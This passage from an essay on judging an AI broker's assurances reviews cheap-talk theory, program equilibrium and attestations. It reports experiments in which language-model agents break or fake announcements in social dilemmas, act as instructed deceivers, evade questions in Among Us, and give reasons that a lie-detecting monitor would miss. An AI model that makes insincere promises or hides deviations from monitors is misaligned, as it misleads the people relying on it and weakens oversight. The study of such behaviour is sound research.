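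Crawford and Sobel's speaker reports a fact, whereas the broker reports what it would do. Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin's *Cheap Talk* (1996) applies two tests to statements of intention. A statement is self-committing if the speaker would want to act on it once the hearer believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the hearer to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two delivery agents have to use different loading docks, and one tells the other, "I'll take dock 2." If the second agent believes this, it goes to dock 1, and the first agent does best by going to dock 2. If the first agent were really heading for dock 1, it would not want to say "dock 2", because both would then go to dock 1. The statement passes both tests, so the second agent can believe it even from a stranger.

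Robert Aumann showed in 1990 that a statement can pass the first test and fail the second. His example is a version of the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other hunts the stag | Other hunts the hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt the stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hunt the hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

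A hunter who expects the other to hunt the stag should do the same, since the stag then yields 9 and the hare 8. "I will hunt the stag" is therefore self-committing. But a hunter who has decided on the hare also wants the other to hunt the stag, because the hare hunter then gets 8 instead of 7. Both kinds of hunter gain by saying "I will hunt the stag", so the other can't tell from the sentence which kind is speaking, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

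If p is the chance that the speaker hunts the stag, the other hunter gets 9p on average by joining and 8p + 7(1 − p) by hunting the hare, so joining is better only if p is above 7/8. If the other hunter starts at 50%, they would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 7, and the promise provides none. Both hunters could end up with hares, even though each would have kept the promise if the other had believed it.

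Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that an agreement to hunt the stag "conveys no information about what the players will do". According to an earlier version of the paper, *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, Farrell and Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected that talk would help anyway. Experiments with people give each side some support. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that communication moved players towards the better outcome in simple coordination games, but did so less reliably when, as in Aumann's game, each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. Messages also seem to help more when the speaker sends them before choosing an action than afterwards.

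The broker's assurance fails the second test, because a broker that would resell also wants the buyer to reserve. Without a penalty, it fails the first test too, because a higher bid would tempt the broker to resell. A large enough penalty would let the assurance pass the first test. The penalty would then give the buyer a reason to expect the block, but that reason would be just as strong if the broker had said nothing.

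### The gain from breaking one's word

To measure the temptation, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* defines a deception incentive. Each player announces a move, and then:

deception incentive = (best payoff the player could get if everyone else did as they announced) − (payoff from keeping its own announcement)

Suppose five diners agree to split a bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If all five announce and order the cheap dish, each is $3 better off. If one diner announces the cheap dish but orders the expensive one, the bill rises to $16, and that diner is $10 − $3.20 = $6.80 better off. The deception incentive is the difference, $3.80. If all five do this, each is $2 better off, which is less than if they had all ordered the cheap dish.

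Suppose the buyer has reserved a block from the broker at $1,000 and a rival offers $1,300. The broker's deception incentive is $300. If the broker must pay the buyer $400 in compensation for reselling the block, it nets only $900 from the rival, so the incentive falls to zero.

The broker's statement can be uninformative even when its deception incentive is zero. In Aumann's game, if both hunters announce that they will hunt the stag, neither can gain by deviating, so the deception incentive is zero, yet the announcements carry no information. The formula assumes that the others will do as they announced, so it doesn't account for a hunter who never believed the other's announcement and always intended to hunt the hare.

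So the buyer has two motives to look for. If the other agent has a motive to give the assurance whatever its policy is, the buyer has reason to doubt that the assurance is evidence of the policy (an undercutting defeater). A chance to profit by reselling is a reason to think the assurance is false (a rebutting defeater). How strong this second reason is depends on how often agents with such a chance take it, and experiments with language models give some idea of how often they do.

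### Nine models and promises they did not choose

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* tested nine models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Qwen3. Each model played six one-shot games in groups of three to five, against players whose announcements the researchers had made up. One game was the shared dinner. In another, players put tokens into a common pool, which pays the group but costs the giver. The other four were about volunteering, fishing in a shared lake, visiting a bar that is fun only when less than half the group goes, and working on a project whose reward depends on the lowest effort in the group.

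The models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average. The smaller Qwen3 model deviated least, at 29.4%, and Gemini 3 Flash most, at 68.2%. The researchers assigned the announcements, rather than letting the models choose them, so that every model would face the same temptations. Each prompt included "You publicly announced" followed by a move, and an instruction to maximise the model's payout. This design tests whether an announcement constrains a model, but not whether the model would have made that announcement. The deviations therefore can't show that a model made a promise insincerely, because the models made no promises themselves.

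The assigned announcements also make the headline figure hard to interpret. In the token game, a player always earns most by contributing nothing. A model that ignored its announcement and always contributed nothing would deviate whenever its assigned number was between 1 and 5, which happens five times in six, or 83% of the time. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the larger Qwen3 model all deviated at that rate. A model that always orders the expensive dish would deviate half the time, and several models deviated exactly 50% of the time in that game. The assigned announcement seems to have had no influence on these models, so a hearer could not have relied on it. However, a model free to choose its words might have announced what it was going to do.

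Many broken promises hurt nobody. In one fishing scenario, the model has announced that it will catch two fish, and the two other players have announced four each. The lake collapses if the total exceeds nine, so everyone gets nothing if the model keeps its word. Catching one fish instead saves the lake. The researchers count this as a lie, though one that benefits everyone. When models could gain by breaking their word without hurting anyone, they did so 72.9% of the time. When they could gain only at the group's expense, they did so 38.4% of the time. So a motive to break a promise is some evidence that a model will break it, but far from proof.

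GPT-5.1 then graded the reasons the models gave for 20,428 deviations. About half of these explanations did not mention the announcement. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". Only about one in six openly mentioned breaking a promise or discussed the announcement as a strategic move. The models differed widely. GPT-5-mini left out the announcement in 83% of its deviations, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen3 model. The prompt asked for only brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning their models display, so leaving out the promise does not prove that a model had overlooked it. But a monitor that looks for mentions of lying would miss most of these deviations.

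### Plans, announcements and actions

In a follow-up by the same group, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played the same six games, this time choosing their own words. They played in groups of five for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan that stated its intended move and what it would announce. The agents then announced their moves in turn, and finally each chose a move in private. After seeing everyone's moves, each agent rated the others' trustworthiness from 1 to 5, and its ratings were added to its instructions for the next round. The researchers ran 126 conditions 20 times each, 18 with copies of a single model and 108 with mixed groups.

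The percentages below show how often agents in the single-model groups broke their announcements.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared dinner | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| Crowded bar | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Shared lake | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteering | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Common pool | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
| Least effort | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the least-effort game, and Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.6% of its announcements about going to the bar. Each model was fairly reliable in at least one game and unreliable in at least one other. Their ranking also changed between games, with Llama the most reliable of the three in the lake game and the least reliable in the common-pool game.

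Some models may have been more reliable when they chose their own announcements. In the least-effort game, GPT-5 had broken 83% of its assigned announcements, while GPT-5.2 broke 57% of its own in the first round and 11% in the last. The comparison is rough because the models differ and GPT-5.2 could learn from earlier rounds. Still, it casts some doubt on the earlier paper's suggestion that models willing to break assigned promises would probably break their own too.

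Each agent wrote down a plan first, so Shi and colleagues could check whether it already intended to break its word. In the games with the most broken promises, it nearly always did, which means the announcements were insincere. GPT-5.2 had planned to break almost all of the announcements it broke in the dinner game, and Llama had planned to break all of those it broke in the bar game.

Elsewhere, many agents announced what they planned to do and then changed their minds. Of the announcements GPT-5.2 broke, it had planned to break only 4.5% in the volunteering game and about a third in the bar game. In both games the best move depends on what the others do, so an agent may well reconsider after hearing their announcements. The broker could likewise be sincere on Monday and still resell on Wednesday when it sees the bid.

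Shi and colleagues caution that the plans, which are text the models generated, may not reflect the computation behind the move. The instructions may also have encouraged deceit. Each agent was told to maximise its outcome, and was asked for its intended move and its planned announcement in separate questions, which could suggest that the two should differ.

### Broken promises that harmed no one

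At the dinner, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents broke almost the same share of their announcements, but in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 agents said they would order the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one, and each earned 2.00 a round. Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and each earned 2.99, almost the maximum for five diners who all cooperate.

A buyer that only counts broken promises would rate these two models equally badly. But someone who watched Llama order dinner for a few rounds could predict its order almost perfectly by reversing what it said. A hearer can learn from statements it knows are nearly always false, but not from statements that are false half the time. The Llama agents, however, gave each other an average trust rating of 1.07 out of 5, close to the lowest possible, even though they cooperated almost perfectly.

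High trust ratings could be just as misleading. When Shi and colleagues mixed Claude and GPT-5.2 agents at the dinner, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to about 4.0. They kept ordering it and earning 2.00, so they had become honest about not cooperating. Similarly, a broker might have a perfect record for accuracy because it told every customer that it would resell.

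Behavior in the first round was also a poor guide to behavior in later rounds. Claude agents broke every announcement they made in the first round of both the dinner and the common pool. At the dinner, the share of announcements they broke fell to 6% in the second round, then later rose to between 12% and 28%. GPT-5.2's share fell from 97% to 5% over ten rounds of the common pool, but rose from 10% to 33% in the volunteering game. An anonymous broker that meets the buyer only once is always in its first round, and never deals with a buyer who remembers what it did.

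### When different models meet

A Llama agent did badly at the dinner when the other four agents were all of another model. With four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82 a round while each of them earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 while each of them earned 2.62. The gaps lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama could see each round how the others had behaved. When Llama spoke last, after hearing the others' announcements, its earnings fell to 0.23 with the GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents.

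Shi and colleagues' explanation is that Llama treats announcements as commitments and adjusts its orders accordingly, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat them as cheap talk. Their data are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that Llama tends to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. This would succeed among other Llamas and fail among agents that take advantage of it. In the all-Llama group, the agents announced the expensive dish to one another but ordered the cheap one. In the group with four Claudes, Llama's orders matched the Claudes' announcements 55% of the time, while the Claudes' orders matched Llama's announcement 80% of the time. We would not expect this if only Llama were following announcements.

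The results of mixing models are hard to predict under either explanation. When two Llama agents played with three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned 4.38 a round and the GPT-5.2 agents about 1.53. Changing one member of the group had reversed which side earned more. Gaps in the common pool were much smaller. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual combination of models before using it.

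The buyer may therefore misread a broker that isn't trying to deceive it. One model might use "I would honour your reservation" as a firm commitment, while another might use it as polite sales talk. The buyer should ask the broker which it means, although the broker could misreport that just as easily. A reply that names a specific obligation at least gives the buyer something to hold the broker's owner to.

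### Reputation, noise and assigned roles

Reputation seems to change which lies agents tell more than how many they tell. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026), 20 agents running GPT-5-mini built up industry and armies while drawing on a shared environment. Agents could attack their neighbours, and declared beforehand whom they would attack next, if anyone. When their instructions didn't mention lying, their next action contradicted 44% of their declarations. When they were explicitly allowed to lie, this rose to 65%.

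Most of these false declarations were bluffs, in which the agent threatened an attack that never came, or diversions, in which it named one target and struck another. Permission to lie doubled diversions from 17% to 34% of declarations. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only about 0.4% to 2% of declarations. When they could see how truthful each neighbour had been, the overall rate of false declarations hardly changed, but they broke promises of peace even less often.

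This is mildly encouraging for the buyer, because a promise of peace is closer to the broker's assurance than a threat is. But the percentages are shares of all declarations, including threats, and the buyer needs to know what share of peace promises the agents broke. Bhandary and colleagues also had no private plans to compare with the declarations, so they would count it as a bluff if an agent announced an attack but sensibly changed its mind after seeing its target build up an army.

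When noise can change an agent's moves, a single broken promise is weaker evidence of dishonesty. Tirapongprasert and colleagues had copies of one small model, Gemma 3 12B, play 30 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. The software reversed 10% of moves at random, so an agent that saw a defection could not tell whether its partner had intended it. The researchers gave each agent a role. Neutral agents were told to maximise their own payoff, benevolent agents to avoid deceiving anyone, and deceptive agents to mislead for their own benefit.

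Benevolent agents deliberately broke none of their promises to cooperate, neutral agents broke 1.1%, and deceptive agents broke 84%. Suppose a hearer knows these rates and thinks that one speaker in ten is deceptive and the rest are neutral. With the random reversals included, a neutral agent visibly defects after about 11% of its promises, and a deceptive agent after about 77%. One visible defection therefore raises the chance that the speaker is deceptive from 10% to about 44%, and a second raises it to about 85%. Similarly, a buyer whose broker fails to deliver once should consider whether something other than the broker's policy was responsible, such as a power cut at the data centre.

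Messages made honest agents more forgiving, because a partner could explain that it meant to cooperate. After mutual defection, neutral agents returned to cooperation with a probability of 0.22 when they could talk and 0.09 when they could not. But deceptive agents could give the same explanation. A deceptive agent's private reasoning also did not indicate whether it would keep its promise, so reading that reasoning would not have helped its partner.

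Deceptive agents did much better when their victims could not withdraw. In a four-player game, agents chose each round between harvesting apples and cleaning up the pollution that stopped the apples growing. One deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 a round when nobody could communicate and 7.13 when everybody could. In 43.1% of the rounds in which deceptive agents harvested, they had pledged to clean. The others kept cleaning because they needed the apples too. In the prisoner's dilemma, a partner could stop cooperating with a liar, and deceptive agents did poorly. A buyer in a market with many brokers is closer to the partner in the prisoner's dilemma, but if only one data centre has capacity on Thursday night, the buyer is closer to the agents who kept cleaning.

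A speaker with something to hide may also avoid making clear statements. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-based games of Among Us, in which a few impostors try to kill the crew without being found out. All the players used Llama 3.2. Of the statements that a classifier labelled deceptive, 91.2% were vague or evasive and only 2.2% were outright falsehoods. Evasion was more common in games where the players ejected more suspects, but it did not make winning more likely.

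These impostors had a role that required concealment but were not told to make false promises, which may be why they behaved so differently from Gemma's deceptive agents. The percentages come from one older model and an automatic classifier, so they may not carry over to other agents. They do suggest that the buyer should notice what the broker avoids saying, and ask again if the broker answers a question about a 30% higher bid by talking about customer satisfaction.

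### How far a good record extends

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect record in the least-effort game gives a buyer little evidence that the model is honest, because players in that game have nothing to gain from lying. All five earn the highest payoff available if they announce full effort and keep their word. The same model broke 61.9% of its announcements about volunteering, where a player can gain by letting someone else volunteer. Records like these favour Fricker's local assessment, in which the hearer judges whether a speaker is trustworthy about a particular subject on a particular occasion, over a general verdict on the speaker or on AI testimony.

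A bad record on one kind of promise is also weaker evidence about other kinds. Llama's broken promises about dinner and the bar would be a poor reason to reject its announcement about the lake, where it kept its word about 90% of the time. Similarly, a log of the broker breaking promises about delivery times, which it cannot always control, would be a weaker reason to doubt its promise about a reservation than a log of two resales.

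How similar two situations are depends mainly on who gains from what. The buyer should set aside the cases where the broker had nothing to gain by breaking its word. It should also check whether customers would have noticed a breach and whether the broker expected to deal with them again. If the answers differ from those for Thursday's block, even a long record is little help in predicting what the broker will do on Thursday.

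The buyer can also choose questions that give the broker less reason to lie. Suppose the broker has two similar blocks at the same price, and the buyer asks which one the broker is less likely to resell. The broker gets a customer either way, so it gains little by naming the wrong block. Models also seem to be more accurate about such comparisons than about how often they misbehave.

Another option is to vary what the broker stands to gain. The buyer could have a second agent ask about the resale policy while making clear that it wants only information, not capacity. If the broker tells this agent that it sometimes resells, but assures the buyer that it never does, the buyer has good evidence that the broker is insincere. Matching answers would be much weaker evidence that it is sincere, because the broker might give everyone the same assurance.

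### From announced moves to conditional reports

In these experiments, an agent announced what it was about to do, whereas the broker says what it would do if a higher bid arrived. The agent in the game acted moments later, usually with its plan still available to it, so it should have known what it intended. Such games are good for studying honesty separately from self-knowledge, but they don't test how well an agent can predict its response to a situation that has not arisen.

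Games also reveal broken promises much more reliably. After each round in Shi and colleagues' study, every player saw what the others had announced and done, and some agents then became more honest. The broker's assurance may never be tested this way, so the broker has less reason to avoid giving a false one. In this respect, the rate of broken promises in repeated games may understate how often agents would misreport a counterfactual policy.

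Other features of the experiments, however, could make agents break their word more often than they would in deployment. The instructions told agents to maximise their payoffs and usually attached no penalty to a broken promise, while a commercial broker's owner may want customers to return. A model can also treat announcements in a game as moves where bluffing is allowed, so a model that bluffs in a game might not lie to a customer. Shi and colleagues warn against using their rates as estimates of deception in deployed systems. The most capable models in these studies, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, now have more capable successors, which may keep their promises more or less often.

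A small change to Shi and colleagues' experiment would bring it closer to the broker's case. In the planning prompt, they asked each agent how it would react to what the others announced, but they compared only the intended move with the announcement and the final choice. Researchers could have agents publish conditional statements, such as "I will order the cheap dish if everyone else announces it", and then run copies of the same agent with different announcements from the others, so that the condition holds for some copies and not for others. This would test the whole report, including the part that would never have come up in an ordinary game.

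## Replacing the report with stronger evidence

If the buyer could read the broker's policy, it would not need the broker's report, because the policy is the most direct evidence of what the broker would do in a situation that has not arisen. Certificates and delivery records are easier to get, but they usually cover only what someone has already observed.

### Programs that read each other

Players can read each other's policies in Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 version of the prisoner's dilemma, which Caspar Oesterheld describes in *Robust program equilibrium* (2018). Each player submits a program instead of choosing a move, and the programs can read each other's source code before they cooperate or defect. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

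Suppose two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the opponent's code is an exact copy of its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. A player who switches to a program that always defects gets only 1, because the other program detects the difference and defects too. In equilibrium, neither program carries out its threat to defect. The threat works because the other player can read it in the code, whereas a player who made the same threat in words would not be bound by it.

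The exact-copy test is fragile. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that if one player adds even a comment to the code, the two programs defect against each other. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that work out for themselves whether an opponent will cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with it. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that logicians can also use to express statements about programs. As long as Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

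Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other and mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation. By Löb's theorem, if Peano arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates, and therefore cooperates itself, which makes P true. Peano arithmetic can prove this much from the two programs' code, so it can also prove P, and each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

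This works even if different people wrote the two FairBots in different programming languages. A real program cannot search infinitely many proofs, but a version that tries every proof up to a fixed length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) describes a related program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's.

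FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot's decision depends on how the opponent would behave in a match that may never take place. The buyer wants to know this kind of fact about the broker, and PrudentBot gets it from the opponent's code without asking the opponent.

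Proofs of this kind are hard to find for programs that weren't designed for them. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, calls it hopeless in practice to formally verify an arbitrary program written by a hostile author. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three ignored it and played randomly. The broker's booking software may be much simpler. If one line of its code rejects all other bids for a reserved block, that rule covers bids of every size, including bids that nobody will ever make. There is no such line to read if a language model makes the decision.

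### Running the other program

A program can also run its opponent to see what the opponent would do. But the opponent may do the same, so that A runs B, which runs A, and so on without end. A similar loop could arise in the buyer's market if the broker honours reservations only for customers who would come back, and the buyer comes back only to brokers that would honour its reservations.

Oesterheld's solution gives each program a small chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise, the program simulates its opponent to see how the opponent would act towards it, then copies that action. This is called grounded simulation because the small chance of cooperating outright eventually ends the chain of simulations.

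Suppose that chance is 5%, and program A doesn't cooperate outright, so it runs a copy of B. That copy doesn't cooperate outright either, so it runs a copy of A, which does. The copy of B then copies that move, the original A copies B's, and A cooperates in the real game. Chains vary in length, but they always end with a program that cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that move. Each call has a 5% chance of being the last, so the average number of calls is 1/0.05, or 20, including the first. About one chain in 170 has more than 100 calls.

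If the opponent always defects, the program cooperates 5% of the time. With the payoffs above, the defector averages 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.20, well below the 3 it could get by cooperating. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Unlike the exact-copy program, this program doesn't depend on how the opponent's code is written, and two such programs cooperate even if they use different small probabilities.

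With more than two players, the method may never finish. If a program in a three-player game runs both of its opponents, each call starts an average of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 new ones, and the number of calls could grow without limit. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) makes the same point about Oesterheld's program, which cannot run more than one simulation against others of its kind without risking an infinite loop. Glass reports that the paper extends the approach to three or more players, but that without a shared source of randomness the approach cannot reach every outcome that program equilibrium allows.

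If a program's behaviour is partly random, running it gives weaker evidence than a proof. Suppose the buyer can run a copy of the broker with a higher bid, and the broker resells in 5% of such cases. One run without a resale would be little evidence against that rate. The buyer would need 59 such runs in a row before the chance of seeing them from this broker fell below 5%. Even then, the runs cover only the bids the buyer tried, and models' behaviour in invented scenarios has been a poor predictor of their behaviour in the original ones.

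### Language models as readers

Language models can often predict what a program will do by reading its code, without a formal proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the names of the strategies. It was still right 84.2% of the time when they had replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't relying on labels such as "Tit for Tat".

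The question was useful because a program gets its highest payoff in a single round by defecting against a player who always cooperates. But it covered only one opponent, and a model could answer correctly without understanding how the program would respond to a defection. The models were also less accurate about programs that use randomness. A buyer that misreads one policy in eight would want other evidence before giving up its alternatives.

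Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had Kimi-K2 agents write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and a third group to deceive where it helped. According to GPT-4o's ratings, only the deceptive agents made much use of feints, meaning programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The deceptive agents did not earn substantially more than their opponents. However, readable code does not guarantee that honest agents win. When the researchers simulated competition among the three kinds of agent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an all-deceptive population was stable, as was an all-cooperative one.

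The agents' programs examined the opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards, relying instead on how the opponent had played. The code an agent read while writing its own program was also one round out of date. Similarly, the buyer's information about the broker's policy would be out of date if the owner changed the policy after the buyer read it.

An agent that can read its partner's policy can also take actions that would otherwise be too risky. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) includes a game in which both players get 11 if they both choose the first action, but −30 each if one chooses the first and the other the second. A player who can see that its partner's program chooses the first action can safely do the same. In the paper, o4-mini writes a program in response to the partner's code, then revises it using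 error messages and the results of play. This method quickly found the best outcome in this game and two other coordination games, but its results were unstable in a harder task where two agents had to collect food together on a grid.

Lin and colleagues used code because one neural network cannot readily interpret another's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A network may have billions of weights, and two networks with very different weights can behave alike. The researchers justify sharing policies directly in fully cooperative settings, where nobody gains from deception, and in certain contests where a system plays against itself. Players in all three coordination games received identical payoffs, but the broker and the buyer do not. These results therefore show that a model can use an honest policy, but they don't show that it would notice a misleading one.

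Glass's experiment uses prose instead of code. In the Open-Strategy Dictator Game, one player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Each player has written a short document describing how it would decide as dictator, and that decision may depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Glass assumes that extra units matter less the more a player has, so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43, about five times as much.

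Claude Opus 4.6 judged every pairing of nine strategies, including each strategy against itself. Mirror, which shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, scored highest at 59.06. The two lowest scores were 48.08 for always sharing and 40.43 for always taking. Both of these strategies were weakly dominated, meaning that some other strategy did at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The three strategies that were not dominated all shared conditionally. These rankings depend on the strategies included and on the payoffs, and Glass finds that taking wins if a shared portion is worth less than half of the whole.

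When Mirror meets Mirror, the rule allows both to share or both to take, since each does what the other would do. Löb's theorem determines the outcome for FairBot, and the 5% chance determines it for Oesterheld's program. In Glass's game, the judging model chose sharing, which Glass defends as what someone writing such a strategy probably intended. A model that interpreted the intention differently could reverse the result even if neither document changed.

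In practice, the judges mostly agreed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same decision as Claude Opus 4.6 in 79 of 81 pairings, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. That is encouraging for a buyer that has to interpret prose instructions, at least short ones. But in Glass's game, one model applies both strategies. The buyer's model would read the broker's instructions on Monday, and a different model would apply them on Wednesday. If the instructions allow exceptions "in unusual circumstances", the two models may disagree about whether a bid 60% higher is unusual.

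Two agents can understand each other's policies and still fail to cooperate. One strategy in the tournament refuses to share with anyone who is generous to players that always take. Another protects unconditional sharers by refusing to share with anyone who would take from them. Both are willing to cooperate in general, but when they meet, each correctly understands the other's rule and takes everything.

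### The text shown and the policy that runs

All these results assume that the text a player reads is the policy that runs. Glass computes each decision from the document, so a player cannot publish one strategy and follow another. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list perfect transparency as a limitation of their study. According to Glass, establishing how a system decides outside the game "is not done by asking" but takes tests, simulations and examination of the system's internals, and the system may be trying to look good in them.

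Suppose the owner sends the buyer booking code that rejects every bid for a reserved block. The data centre may run different code, a manager may be able to cancel reservations by hand, or the owner may later replace the code. The buyer could therefore read the code correctly and still be wrong about whether a future bid will be rejected.

The problem is worse when the text is an instruction to a language model, which may accept the instruction and then break it. This kind of reading works only for the part of the decision that ordinary software makes. If the owner wants buyers to trust the reservation, moving the decision from the model into the booking software would make the policy easier to read and harder to change through persuasion.

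One way to narrow the gap is to have someone other than the owner run the policy. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes writing agreements between agents as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically on a shared ledger. Such a contract could name a backup supplier and pay it if the first one missed a deadline. Both parties can read the code, and neither can substitute another version if the contract does not allow changes. But the contract controls only what is on the ledger, so it cannot make the data centre deliver the block, though it can move the broker's deposit to the buyer if the block doesn't arrive.

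### What a signature can bind

If the owner runs the policy, the buyer needs evidence that the policy it read is the one running. An attestation is a signed statement by a third party or by hardware about an agent's identity, code or test results. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true.

An identity attestation can link the broker to the data centre's owner. The buyer then knows whose record to look up and whom to hold responsible, and it needs to know both before a reputation can be useful. However, the buyer learns nothing about higher bids from the attestation.

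An attestation of code gives more evidence about situations that have not arisen. Some processors can sign a statement identifying the software they have loaded, usually by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the software does. If the fingerprint matches the forty lines that the buyer read, those lines are running on that machine. The buyer can then rely on its reading for every bid the code covers. The buyer still has to know that this machine makes the final decision, and must either check again on Wednesday or have some assurance that the owner cannot change the code before then.

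If the broker is a language model, a fingerprint of its weights and instructions would show that it is the same system that somebody tested, but not how it behaves in untested cases. Attested test results without a fingerprint describe behaviour, but the owner may have replaced the model since the test.

Owners may not want to reveal their code or their customers' bids. Tomašev and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data. In principle, the owner could commit to a secret booking program and prove that it returns "reject" for a $1,300 bid on a reserved block, even though nobody has made that bid. The proof would cover only the committed program, so the buyer would still need to know that the data centre uses it.

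Attestations can also pass along a chain. If the broker relies on a second data centre, Tomašev and colleagues propose that the broker monitor it and send the buyer a signed report. The buyer then relies on the broker's ability to monitor, which a third party could certify. Coady's regress then arises again, because somebody has to vouch for the third party. The regress ends only when the buyer or someone it trusts checks a result directly.

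### Why reliable sellers disappear

Without such evidence, the harm goes beyond the buyer's one reservation. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) argues that the protocols agents use to advertise their skills recreate a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Buyers of used cars could not tell good ones from "lemons", so they paid an average price for both, and owners of good cars stopped selling. Current protocols let an agent list a skill but have no field for how reliably the agent performs it.

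Suppose half the brokers in a market honour 92% of their reservations and the other half honour 55%, the two rates used in Mittal's simulation. If a delivered block is worth $1,000 and an undelivered one is worth nothing, a reservation is worth $920 from a reliable broker and $550 from an unreliable one. Both kinds of broker make the same promise, so buyers pay the average, $735. A reliable broker loses $200 per reservation by turning down better offers, which leaves it with $535, while an unreliable broker keeps the full $735.

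Any one reliable broker can therefore gain $200 by becoming unreliable, and its decision barely affects the average. When only one broker in ten is still reliable, the price has fallen to $587. Eventually all the brokers are unreliable and earn $550 each, although one that buyers could recognise as reliable would earn $920 − $200 = $720. This can happen without anyone being especially dishonest, because buyers have no reason to pay more for reliability they cannot see.

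A test can separate the two kinds of broker if faking a pass costs an unreliable broker more than it gains. An unreliable broker that passes for a reliable one earns an extra $920 − $550 = $370. Suppose passing the test costs a reliable broker $50 and an unreliable one $400. The reliable broker takes the test and keeps $670 after both its costs. The unreliable broker would keep only $520, so it does better to skip the test and accept $550. Mittal proves a general version of this result and illustrates it with a simulation, but does not measure a real market.

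Another advantage of tests over promises is that the buyer doesn't need to know why a claim is false. Mittal is mainly concerned with agents that sincerely overestimate themselves. A penalty for lying would not deter these agents, because they don't think they are lying, but a good test would still catch the false claim.

Mittal suggests that callers set an agent tasks whose answers they already know. A caller can similarly test a policy report by creating the situation it describes. The buyer's company could reserve a cheap block through one agent and have another agent offer more for it. If the broker resells the block, the company has evidence that contradicts any promise never to do so. If the broker refuses, the company has seen one case of the behaviour it cares about. However, the broker might recognise the test, or might act differently if an established customer made a larger bid.

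### The notary and the bribe

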